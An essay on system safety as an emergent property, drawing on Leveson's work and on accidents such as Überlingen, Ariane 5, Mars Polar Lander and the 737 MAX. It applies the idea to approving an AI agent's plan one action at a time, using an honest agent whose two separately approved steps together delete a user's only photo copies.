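# Safety as a property of whole systems, and what it means for approving AI plans step by step

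## What does it mean to call safety a property of the whole system?

System safety is a branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents by studying how the parts of a system affect one another. American aerospace engineers started it in the 1950s to cope with the growing complexity of military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its parts. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the best-known modern statement of this claim, uses the example of a valve in a chemical plant. Nobody can tell whether the plant is safe by examining the valve alone, and "the safety of the valve" means nothing unless we know where the valve sits and what it is connected to.

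This matters when people approve a large thing piece by piece. Drug agencies mostly assess one drug at a time, and people who use an AI agent (a program that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer) often approve its actions one at a time. Because safety is a property of the whole system, a careful check of each piece may not be enough.

### Losses, hazards and parts

A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid, such as death, damage or a failed mission. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing hazards, describes how rental cars once brought the ferries of Washington State to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferries were stuck until enough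 tow trucks arrived to drag the cars ashore. The handbook mentions no injuries, but the ferries had stopped carrying people, and it counts a failed mission as a loss. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses a narrower definition that limits harm to physical injury to people. The car-safety researcher Philip Koopman (2024) has proposed a wider term than the standard's, which also includes damage to property and costs to society.

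A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some conditions of its environment. If a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material, whether anyone dies depends on the wind and on how close the nearest town is. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have had no say in where the town is, but they can control the release, so they treat the release as the hazard. The *system boundary* separates what an analysis models as the system from what it treats as environment. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it to include whatever the designers have some control over. Peter Ladkin, who otherwise defers to Leveson on terminology, argues that her earlier definitions of hazard and risk fail on a simple example. The claim that safety is a property of the whole system can hold even if Ladkin is right, because it depends only on the difference between a dangerous state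 and the harm that may follow.

A *component* is any part an analyst chooses to divide the system into, such as a valve, a program or a pilot. A component can itself be analyzed as a system. An *interface* is where one component's output becomes another's input, and it includes what that output means on each side.

People tend to forget that an interface includes the meaning of its signals. Leveson and Thomas discuss an aircraft in which one computer broadcasts a signal that the wing flaps are extended, and several other functions use it. Suppose the flap engineers start computing that signal from the position of the pilot's lever instead of the position of the flaps. The signal's name, format and interface document stay the same, but it now carries what the pilot asked for, which may differ from what the flaps have done. The designers of the functions that use the signal are the people who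 could see why that matters, and nobody has told them.

### Reliable is not the same as safe

*Reliability* is the probability that a part does what it was specified to do, over a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure it for a valve on a test bench. (Leveson concedes that this simplifies a little, since heat or magnetic interference can degrade a part.) A part fails only when it does not do what its specification requires. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed.

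Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties and that neither implies the other. A system made of reliable parts can therefore be unsafe, although people tend to assume it is safe.

A reliable part can be unsafe. A gun that fires every time someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in a desert with nobody for hundreds of miles and in a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe only in the desert.

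An unreliable part can also be safe. Old railway signals had an arm that a signalman moved with a cable, and weights made the arm drop to STOP if the cable broke. If the cables on a line broke every month, the signals would show STOP when the track was clear and trains would run late, but no train would enter an occupied stretch of track because of a broken cable.

Even there, safety comes partly from the rest of the railway, because a train can usually stand still without danger. Automatic train doors are harder to make safe, because there is no one position in which a broken door is always safe. The doors must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere if passengers need to escape.

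Leveson argues that even a system that is reliable as a whole can be unsafe. A chemical plant can turn out its product dependably while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. Improving reliability can sometimes even make a system less safe. A stronger tank will burst less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" focused on parts that fail and how those failures combine in unexpected ways. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that parts that have not failed can also interact unsafely.

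### Weight, and a door

Some properties of a whole do follow from its parts, and weight is the obvious one. To find the weight of a machine, one can weigh the pieces on different days in different buildings and add up the numbers:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

This lets a designer check a weight limit piece by piece. If the designer splits a limit of 1,000 kilograms into allowances for ten parts, and each part keeps to its allowance, then the machine keeps to its limit, and nobody has to see it assembled to know that. A *compositional property* is one that the whole has whenever each of its parts has it, and keeping to a weight allowance is an example. Strictly, weight is not inside an object, because it is a relation between mass and gravity, as Gavan Lintern, who writes on safety science, notes. But bolting two parts together does not change either part's relation to the planet.

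Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which this sort of piecemeal analysis works. The parts must operate independently and behave the same when examined alone as they do in the assembled system. There can be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and it must be possible to examine the interactions two at a time and then combine the results. Engineers often make assumptions like these when they compute reliability. If a machine needs three parts to work, each works with probability 0.99, and they fail independently, then all three work with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.97. This correctly gives the chance that every part meets its specification, but it doesn't show whether the specifications, taken together, describe a safe machine.

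Now take an electrical cabinet with one rule: the power must never be on while the access door is open. The rule heads a list of safety constraints in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes*, from a 2016 course on system safety. The cabinet has four possible states:

| Power | Door | Hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| off | closed | no |
| off | open | no |
| on | closed | no |
| on | open | yes |

One inspector decides whether the cabinet's power may be on, and another decides whether its door may be open. Both correctly say yes, because the cabinet is useless without power and can't be repaired without opening the door. But together their answers permit the power to be on while the door is open, which is the only dangerous state in the table.

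The inspectors could not have prevented this by being more careful, because separate rules for the power and the door permit every combination of what each rule permits. If the power may be on and the door may be open, then the power may be on with the door open. The inspectors could rule that out only by never letting the power come on or never letting the door open, and either ban would also exclude harmless states. Allowing all three harmless states and excluding only the dangerous one requires a person or mechanism that takes both the power and the door into account, such as a switch that cuts the power when the door opens.

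Safety is an *emergent property*, which means it belongs to the whole system and depends on how the parts interact. STAMP, Leveson's model of how accidents happen, treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints on the behaviour of the whole system.

The parts still matter. If the cabinet runs on a voltage too low to hurt anyone, the rule about the door becomes unnecessary, at least as protection against shock. Leveson and Thomas rank such "intrinsically safe" designs above any device that guards against a danger still present. John Stoop similarly argues in *Safety* that designers should deal early with the hazards intrinsic to a technology instead of waiting for them to emerge in operation. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, identify special cases in which engineers can split a safety goal partly among the subsystems. Checking parts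 is therefore worthwhile, but in general it isn't enough to show that the whole system is safe.

### "Emergent" does not mean mysterious

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters, gives a plain definition of "emergent". A property is emergent if it "has a parsimonious description in terms of composed systems" and becomes needlessly complex or difficult to express at a smaller scale, such as that of the components. The cabinet's rule fits this definition because it takes only one short sentence to state for the whole cabinet. Written as a fact about the power supply alone, it becomes something like "the supply may be on except when another object, about which the supply has no information, is in a certain position", which is true but very hard to work with.

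The idea comes from systems theory, which engineers and biologists began to develop in the 1930s and 1940s. It became institutionally established only in the 1950s, according to Peter Checkland's *Soft Systems Methodology* (2000). Checkland made emergence one of its principles. *Emergence (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, quotes him as saying that whole entities have properties that are "meaningful only when attributed to the whole, not to its parts".

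Philosophers have sometimes meant something much stronger by a property of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, C. D. Broad held in 1925 that the characteristic properties of certain wholes cannot be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other wholes. The cabinet's hazard is not such a property, because anyone who knows what electricity does to people and what doors are for can work it out in a few seconds.

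Leveson makes this slightly less clear by calling emergent properties "irreducible". But her example is the shape of an apple, which she says can eventually be explained in terms of its cells, though the word "shape" has no use at the level of a single cell. *Accident analysis and systems thinking*, a post about her work on the blog Understanding Society, also interprets her as saying that the whole has properties its components lack, and that these depend on how the components interact. The philosopher William Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, reports that most scientists use "emergence" this way and that this use is fully compatible with explaining wholes by their parts. He considers a property emergent when it is not simply the sum of the parts' properties. Emergence in this sense comes in degrees and can vary with how one divides the system into parts.

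Emergent hazards can be foreseeable. Kroll and colleagues consider it a common misconception that disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal arose from freak interactions nobody could have predicted. They argue that people knew of the hazards beforehand but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. This is a strong claim to make about every disaster, but it is a useful correction to that misconception. Someone who looks at the whole system can see interactions that someone inspecting only the parts might miss.

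"Safety" has a narrower meaning in program verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about software. There, a "safety property" is a statement that some specified bad thing never happens during any run of a program. The rule about the door has that form. But a program can satisfy every safety property on its list and still take part in an accident, because the people who wrote the list may have missed something. John Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* describes how engineers verify properties P, Q and R, and the system then fails in operation because of a property S that no one had thought of. Safety in the wider sense, the absence of losses, also covers S.

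### Approving a plan one action at a time

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to free up space on her full laptop and cut her spending on subscriptions, and the agent asks her permission before each action. It first asks to delete the photographs on the laptop, because her cloud storage holds a copy of every one. She checks that it does and allows the deletion. The agent then asks to cancel the cloud storage, which costs ten dollars a month and which she hasn't opened since spring. She allows that too. Some weeks later the storage company clears out the closed account, deleting the only remaining copies of her photographs.

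The agent did what it said it would do both times, and it was not trying to destroy her photographs. Deleting the laptop copies or cancelling the cloud subscription is harmless as long as the other copies remain. The cabinet example has the same structure, with the power and the door in place of the two copies. She might have noticed the danger, but by the second request she was answering a question about a subscription.

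*Step approval* means accepting or rejecting each action of a plan separately, before the agent carries it out. *Whole-plan approval* means judging all the actions together against constraints on the whole system, such as "at least one copy of every photograph must survive". When each action in an AI system's plan looks acceptable by itself, what can its approvers conclude about the plan? If that is less than they think, what would they have to examine instead?

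## How can an accident happen when every part works?

In the laptop example, two harmless actions together destroy something. Engineers encountered this kind of problem long before AI agents existed. Leveson calls it a *component interaction accident*, one that arises from interactions among parts that have each met their requirements. In a *component failure accident*, by contrast, one or more parts break. The usual defences against breakage, such as stronger or spare parts, don't prevent accidents caused by interactions among working parts.

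Leveson's writing and teaching use the examples of a chemical reactor in England, a NASA spacecraft, and two aircraft that collided over southern Germany. In all three, some parts helped cause the loss by doing exactly what their designers wanted, though the claim that *no* part failed is harder to defend.

### The batch reactor

*A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) describes a chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that took heat out of the reactor. The computer's designers had specified that if a sensor reported a fault anywhere in the plant, the computer was to leave every control at its current setting and sound an alarm.

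One day the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the cooling water stayed at a low flow. While the operators investigated the gearbox, the reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the reactor's contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The computer followed its specification, and the water kept flowing at the rate the computer had set. The relief valve opened as it should, and the operators responded sensibly to the alarm they had. Leveson and Stephanopoulos conclude that "there were no component failures involved in this accident".

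An older account by Trevor Kletz contradicts them on one point. In October 1981, he described the incident in IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a safety newsletter of the British chemical company ICI. According to Kletz, the operators found that the oil level was normal and the signal was false. So something in the gearbox's sensing equipment failed, and a more reliable sensor would have prevented the release that day.

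It would not have made the plant safe, though. If the gearbox really had been low on oil, a perfect sensor would have sent the same signal and the computer would have frozen the same controls at the same moment. The danger came from the freezing rule and the stage the batch had reached. Before the catalyst went in, there was no reaction to cool. Once the water had reached its full flow, holding it there would probably have done no harm. Between those two points the reactor had catalyst and little cooling, which was acceptable only if it was brief, and the rule prolonged it.

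The plant had been through a hazard study, but Kletz says the people who did it treated the computer as a "black box" and did not understand what went on inside it. He classes this as a fault of analysis, separate from faults in hardware or software, and thinks such faults are probably the most serious hazard computers bring. He advises asking exactly how the computer will respond to every possible deviation in every operating mode, because the right response during start-up may be wrong later in the batch.

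In her *System Safety* lecture slides, Leveson turns the lesson into a constraint on the whole plant that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst is added. For the software, this becomes a rule to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Some water was flowing during the accident, so a literal reading of the constraint would have permitted what happened. The constraint has to require enough water to carry off the heat for as long as the reaction produces it.

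### Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 and lost it that December during landing. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the most likely sequence of events. The lander had three legs that unfolded during the descent, each with a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. When the sensors showed a touchdown, the flight software had to shut off the descent engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over.

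The sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this was normal behaviour for the sensors, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the software's designers did not allow for it. The program apparently registered the false signals as a touchdown while the lander was still high above the ground. When it started using the sensor data at 40 metres, it shut off the engines. The lander fell to the surface, hitting it at 22 metres per second, or about 50 miles per hour.

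In Leveson's slides, the requirements for the whole lander state that the computer should read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere to keep the processor's workload constant. They also state that the computer should not *use* the readings until the lander was close to the surface. (The slides give 12 metres for this, while her paper puts the actual event at 40.) The software requirements she sets beside them omit this last condition. There was a good reason to start reading early, but it meant that the program was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded.

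Nobody has proved that the software flaw caused the crash, though the flaw itself is better established. In *Testimony of Thomas Young*, Young, who had chaired an independent review of NASA's Mars missions, told the House Science Committee that the lander sent back no data from its landing. He said that extensive tests had shown premature engine shutdown to be the most probable cause, but he also listed others, including loss of control and a parachute that came down on top of the lander. JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission for NASA, ran its own inquiry, *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). Its board also judged several explanations plausible, including a surface too rough for the lander's design, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

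### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. All 71 people on both aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

Two separate systems existed to keep the aircraft apart. One was a Swiss air traffic controller on the ground. The other was TCAS, a device on board each aircraft that detects nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

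The aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at the same height, about 36,000 feet. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. In BFU's transcript of the Tupolev's cockpit recording, one crew member says "It says 'climb'" and another says "He is guiding us down". Both aircraft descended. The Boeing's crew was following TCAS and reported this by radio. Eight seconds before the impact, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, more than 1,000 feet below where they had started.

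Leveson's slides reduce this to a simple picture. If only the controller had given instructions, the aircraft would have been safe, and the same is true of TCAS. The danger came from having both, with nothing to coordinate them. Setting out the choices makes this easier to see:

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing follows TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | aircraft separate | aircraft separate |
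| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | aircraft separate | both descend |

This table shows the same pattern as the one for the electrical cabinet. Neither descent is dangerous alone, and only one of the four combinations keeps the aircraft at the same height.

TCAS and the Boeing's crew both did what TCAS's designers intended, but other parts of the system had problems. Flight International reported that the controller told the Tupolev's crew the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at about ten o'clock, ahead and to the left. Maintenance work that night had also left him without the visual display of the ground system's conflict alert, which should have warned him that the aircraft were getting too close. His normal telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were unavailable too, and staff at one of those centres saw the danger but could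 not get through to him. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the final report also criticised training and safety management at Skyguide, the controller's employer, and Skyguide accepted the criticism.

The Überlingen collision therefore resulted partly from failures of individual parts and partly from how the parts interacted. If the controller had acted sooner and the missing equipment had been available, TCAS would probably never have had to intervene. But TCAS could still have prevented the collision if its instruction had not conflicted with the controller's.

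### Three ways for working parts to combine badly

The lander shows what happens when the designers of one part make a wrong assumption about another. The software engineers had been told that a signal from the legs meant the lander was on the ground, but the people who understood the legs knew it could also mean the legs had just unfolded. The aircraft whose wing-flap signal changed its meaning had the same problem. Testing the software against its requirements won't reveal the problem, because the wrong assumption is in the requirements. To find it, someone has to ask both the people who send a signal and the people who use it what it means, and compare their answers.

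At Überlingen, the air traffic controller and TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, gave conflicting commands. Each had a sensible plan for separating the aircraft, but each plan depended on both crews following it. The conflict could arise only because the system had more than one source of instructions. Adding a second safeguard normally makes a system safer, and TCAS does prevent collisions, but every safeguard that can issue orders also needs a rule about which orders take priority. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Safety Introduction* uses the accident as a teaching case and treats the controller and TCAS as uncoordinated "control agents".

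The reactor had a problem of order and timing. Adding catalyst was safe if more cooling followed, and freezing the controls was safe at most points in the batch, but nobody had specified what should happen if the freeze came between the catalyst and the cooling. Problems like this are hard to see in a list of approved operations, because the list usually doesn't mention what must not happen between one operation and the next. A reviewer who was asked to approve "add the catalyst" and then, separately, "hold all controls if there is a fault" would have no reason to refuse either.

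A real accident can fit more than one of these types. The lander's loss also involved timing, since the program read the signal at one point in the descent and acted on it at another. The reactor's designers also wrongly assumed that a plant left alone stays as safe as it was.

### Did nothing fail?

A critic could object that something fails in every accident. If the software met its requirements and the spacecraft still crashed, then the requirements or the design failed. Journalists described the lander's loss this way at the time. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) blamed missing code and inadequate testing, and the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* blamed a "software flaw". On this view, "no part failed" is true only because Leveson has chosen a narrow meaning for "failed".

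Her definition ties failure to a part's own specification, which implies that where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, nothing can fail. Notes from the University of Auckland, which describe usage as not standard, instead separate *errors* (mistakes people make), *faults* (defects in the system) and *failures* (behaviour that the design did not intend). Their example is Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. The notes count leaving code from the older Ariane 4 in the new rocket as an error, and the leftover code itself as a fault. Leveson stresses that both guidance computers, the main one and its backup, shut down "exactly as they were designed to do" when they met a value they could not handle. These descriptions are compatible, because they blame people's decisions and a defect in the design, and neither implies that a computer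 broke.

The objection is stronger when we apply Leveson's definition to her own examples. The reactor had a false signal. Her book says that the lander's software performed correctly, as its requirements specified, but her earlier paper says that the software was also required to protect against premature touchdown signals. If that requirement counts, the software did not meet it, and by her definition it failed. In her 2026 paper *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson writes that software does not "fail" unless the hardware beneath it does. That claim is even harder to defend, because a program with a typing mistake can miss its written requirements on perfect hardware, which is a failure under the definition in her book.

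It may be impossible to say whether the Tupolev's crew failed at Überlingen. Leveson's slides list the pilots' duties, which include carrying out the manoeuvres that TCAS orders and following the controller's instructions. The crew could not do both, so they broke one requirement by obeying the other, and whether they failed depends on which requirement we judge them by. The final report also found that the international rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous, according to FlightGlobal.

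The claim that nothing failed is too strong, at least for these cases. But I don't think the argument about safety needs that claim, and we can see why if we accept the objector's use of the word "failed".

We can always say that some part failed in an accident if we write the specifications broadly enough, for instance by requiring each part to do whatever keeps the whole system safe. By that standard, the lander's software failed and so did the reactor's computer. But then nobody can test the computer by itself, because checking it against its specification requires knowing about the catalyst, the cooling water, how fast the reactor heats up and what the operators will do when they hear an alarm. Somebody still has to understand the whole system to tell whether the part meets its specification.

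An inspector judges a part by whether it would have passed a check against the specification that existed before the accident. The reactor's computer, the leg sensors and TCAS would all have passed, and replacing any of them with a new copy would have changed nothing. Ariane 5 came close to testing this, because its backup computer was running the same software and shut down too. A spare part protects against wear, but not against a bad instruction that both copies follow.

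Checking individual parts is still useful. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the plant had malfunctioning sensors and stuck valves, which a part-by-part inspection could have found. Leveson and Stephanopoulos say that stopping there would miss the management problems that led several components to fail at once. In the 2026 paper, Leveson accepts that many losses still result from broken components, but argues that losses from parts that work as designed are growing in number and importance. She picked her three accidents as illustrations, so they can't show how common such losses are, which would require a count.

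## Do most software-related accidents come from requirements and interfaces?

Leveson says they do. In her 2004 study of spacecraft losses, she writes that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and elsewhere, have involved flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. She adds that the software did what its designers intended. Her *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* makes the slightly weaker claim that in most such accidents the software operates exactly as specified.

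A mistake that begins with the requirements can still produce a program that does not meet its specification. For example, a programmer might misunderstand a correct requirement. That mistake supports Leveson's view of where accidents come from, but someone could find it by checking the program alone against its specification. The same check would not reveal a requirement that is missing or wrong.

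### Errors caught before launch

Leveson's main statistical evidence is a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lutz examined 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, found during integration and system testing, when engineers run the parts together. She classed 209 of them as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. According to The Morning Paper's summary of the study, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, she asked for each error what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what weakness in the engineers' process had allowed that mistake.

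In about half of the safety-related errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), a function existed but did not follow the functional requirements. In the others, the program left out a necessary operation, used a wrong value for a condition or limit, or interacted wrongly with another component. Poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, caused the great majority of the wrong interactions. Apart from these wrong interactions, the errors happened mainly because people had not recognised or understood a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing.

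Lutz's results support Leveson on where dangerous mistakes begin. They give less support to the idea that the software met its specification, because about half of the dangerous errors were departures from the functional requirements.

Lutz also counted errors, not accidents, and the engineers caught these errors before they could do harm. The programmers had presumably already tested their modules separately, which would have removed many coding mistakes and left the errors that appear only when the parts run together.

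The study does have a comparison group, which the others lack. Lutz compared 209 safety-related errors with 178 that were not safety-related, and found that the safety-related ones came more often from inadequate requirements, while the rest came more often from the design phase. Of the errors involving wrong values for conditions and limits, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all errors.

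### Thirty-four control systems

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reviewed 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that runs industrial machinery, and gave each a primary cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the results:

| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
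| Changes after the system went into service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

An alarm can work as specified and still fail because the specification was inadequate. The *Control* chapter of *What Went Wrong?* describes a low-pressure alarm meant to warn people when a firefighting water supply was unavailable. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm didn't sound. The designers had specified an alarm that detected low pressure, but they wanted to know whether water was available.

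The same chapter opens with a line, credited to HSE, that inadequate specification was "the main cause" of control system failure. That is true if "main" means the largest of five categories, but about 19 of the 34 incidents had a different primary cause. HSE's method is also awkward because it gives each incident only one primary cause, so an analyst would have to choose between the batch reactor's false signal and its badly specified response to signals.

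The incidents are also old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the incident analysis from the 1995 edition unchanged because, it says, the findings still apply. People still rely on the publication, which IPESearch's trade press article *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) calls one of the most cited on functional safety. The review covers control systems in general, so some of the incidents may have had little to do with software.

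### From five losses to fifty-five incidents

Leveson's 2004 study covers five spacecraft accidents: the losses of Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander and NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a Titan rocket launch that left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit, and a four-month loss of contact with SOHO, a solar observatory. She found similar weaknesses behind all of them, including overconfidence in software, unclear responsibility, poor communication and poor specifications. She also sees unsafe interactions between components in all five.

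But she chose these accidents herself too, and she did not compare them with successful missions. Overconfidence and patchy documentation may be just as common in projects whose spacecraft arrive safely.

In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, analyses a larger set of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and caused a loss or a close call. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting them. The software produced wrong output in 85% of the incidents and no output in the other 15%, for example because it crashed.

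Wrong output is harder to detect than no output, and a backup running the same program will probably repeat the error. Prokop's teams judged that restarting the computer would have cleared the problem in only 4 of the 55 incidents.

Wrong output can also come from a typing mistake, so the 85% does not measure how often the requirements were wrong. The more relevant number is the 40% of incidents (22 of 55) that adding code could have prevented. Prokop says one could equate missing code with missing requirements, but she is reluctant to do so because requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to prevent many of these errors. Her measure can also miss wrong requirements, because code that fully implements one can still cause an accident.

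Prokop's teams attributed only 10 incidents, or 18%, to poor programming or traditional computer science errors. (The paper's abstract gives 16%, but its results and table give 18%.) One incident is in both groups, so 24 of the 55 are in neither. These include bad commands from operators, wrong values in data files, and faulty logic that the teams did not consider poor programming, as when a Soyuz spacecraft ran the wrong code to leave orbit. In her slides on the same data, Prokop (2024) says errors in code and logic account for most incidents but very few are "mistakes".

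### Why Ariane 5's backup did not help

Ariane 5's two guidance computers used software from Ariane 4, including a function for aligning the equipment before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, in case the countdown stopped in its last few seconds and had to resume. Ariane 5 did not need it after lift-off, but the engineers left it running.

The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed, and the software converted it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, so the number became too large. The specification required a computer to shut down after such an error, and both computers did, almost at the same time. According to Easterbrook's lecture slides (2005), the main flight computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swung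 the engine nozzles as far as they would go. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) says that the rocket left its path and broke up at about 3,700 metres.

Easterbrook also explains the decisions that led to this. The engineers left the conversion unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and because their analysis had shown that the number could not physically get too large on Ariane 4. They thought it unwise to change software that worked. They made the computer shut down after an error because they assumed errors came from random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup is a sensible response.

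Each decision made sense given the engineers' assumptions, but those assumptions did not fit the new rocket. BTW Media reports that the computers' specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so testing against it would not have exposed the mismatch. Tests of the larger system could not expose it either, because they used simulated outputs in place of the real units.

People classify the accident differently even though so much is known about it. Leveson attributes the loss of guidance data to specification and design errors. Prokop's table lists the accident as a programming error with no missing code, although a check on the size of the number would have been additional code. In *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997), Le Lann writes that the Inquiry Board blamed poor software engineering, and offers a different account from the perspective of systems engineering. The accident's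 category in a data set therefore depends partly on who classifies it.

### Approving the 737 MAX in pieces

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, a new automated function that could push the aircraft's nose down. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019) reports that MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, acting on false data from a single sensor measuring angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

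The FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator, later listed several safety issues with the design, including MCAS's use of a single sensor, the way it reset itself and issued repeated commands, and the amount of control it had over the aircraft's trim, the setting that tilts the nose up or down. These features made one another more dangerous. If MCAS had compared two sensors, a false reading from one would probably not have set it off. If it had pushed the nose down only once, or more weakly, the pilots would have had a better chance of recovering.

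The design also relied on the pilots to notice an unwanted push and counter it. In effect, this was another requirement, and Boeing assumed the crew would meet it during an emergency. Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it* reports that the pilots had "mere seconds" to fight the system. According to Reuters, an international panel that reviewed the approval criticised assumptions Boeing made in designing the aircraft.

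That panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe, and people from the FAA and NASA. It found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel called the documentation "extensive and fragmented". Boeing's description also lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. Without those details, a reviewer can't work out what a false sensor reading will do to the aircraft, even by reading each document carefully.

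Fragmentation was not the only problem. Hawaiʻi Public Radio reports that the panel found Boeing had withheld critical details from the FAA. AIN (2019) reports that the panel criticised the FAA's "limited involvement" and its poor awareness of what MCAS did, as well as "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff doing certification work. We can't tell from this how much a complete assessment would have helped if Boeing had still left out important facts. A sensor also gave false data, so this was not an accident in which every part worked.

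According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing later had to explain how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for its systems were connected, and how it used analysis of individual failures to check them from the bottom up. The board accepted an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020, more than a year after the second crash.

### Mistakes that a check of the part could find

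Some accidents do involve ordinary programming mistakes. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a machine that treats cancer with radiation, gave patients massive overdoses. Prokop's table lists four deaths and two lasting injuries, and links the fault to the speed at which operators entered data. Her teams classed it as a programming error with no missing code. A mistake that depends on timing is hard to find, but finding this one did not require rethinking what the machine should do, since nobody wanted the dose to depend on typing speed.

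The 1999 Titan launch of a Milstar satellite is an even simpler example. According to Prokop, someone left out a decimal in a data file. Leveson explains that the resulting wrong constant made the rocket's upper stage treat its roll rate as zero. The stage lost control, used up its thruster fuel trying to correct itself, and left the satellite in the wrong orbit.

Comparing the constant in the file with the intended one would have caught the mistake, but no one was responsible for doing so. The independent testers used default values instead of the values loaded for the flight. Before launch, an engineer noticed that the stage was not sensing the Earth's rotation and left a voice message for the people who could have explained it, but they never spoke to her directly. These failures support Leveson's argument that organisations cause accidents, but not the claim that the software met its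 specification.

Mars Climate Orbiter is harder to classify. NASA lost it in September 1999 when it entered the Martian atmosphere too low. A ground program had written thruster data in English units, but the navigators' trajectory models needed metric units. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the data understated the thrusters' effect by that factor.

Leveson reports several explanations for the accident. The official investigation recommended training the programmers to follow the interface specification, which implies that they had violated it. The developers agreed that the specification required metric units, but said they had adapted an equation from an earlier mission without noticing that it contained the conversion factor, which nobody had clearly labelled. James Oberg, writing in IEEE Spectrum, claimed that JPL had never specified the units. All of these explanations describe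 an interface problem, so the accident supports the claim that interfaces cause accidents. But the program could have met its specification only if Oberg was right.

Similar mistakes had caused earlier failures. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, which re-examines 31 cases, includes a Soviet Mars probe that never left Earth's vicinity in 1971 because of a mix-up between hours and years, and an Indian rocket that failed in 1993, three years before Ariane 5, because of an overflow in its control software.

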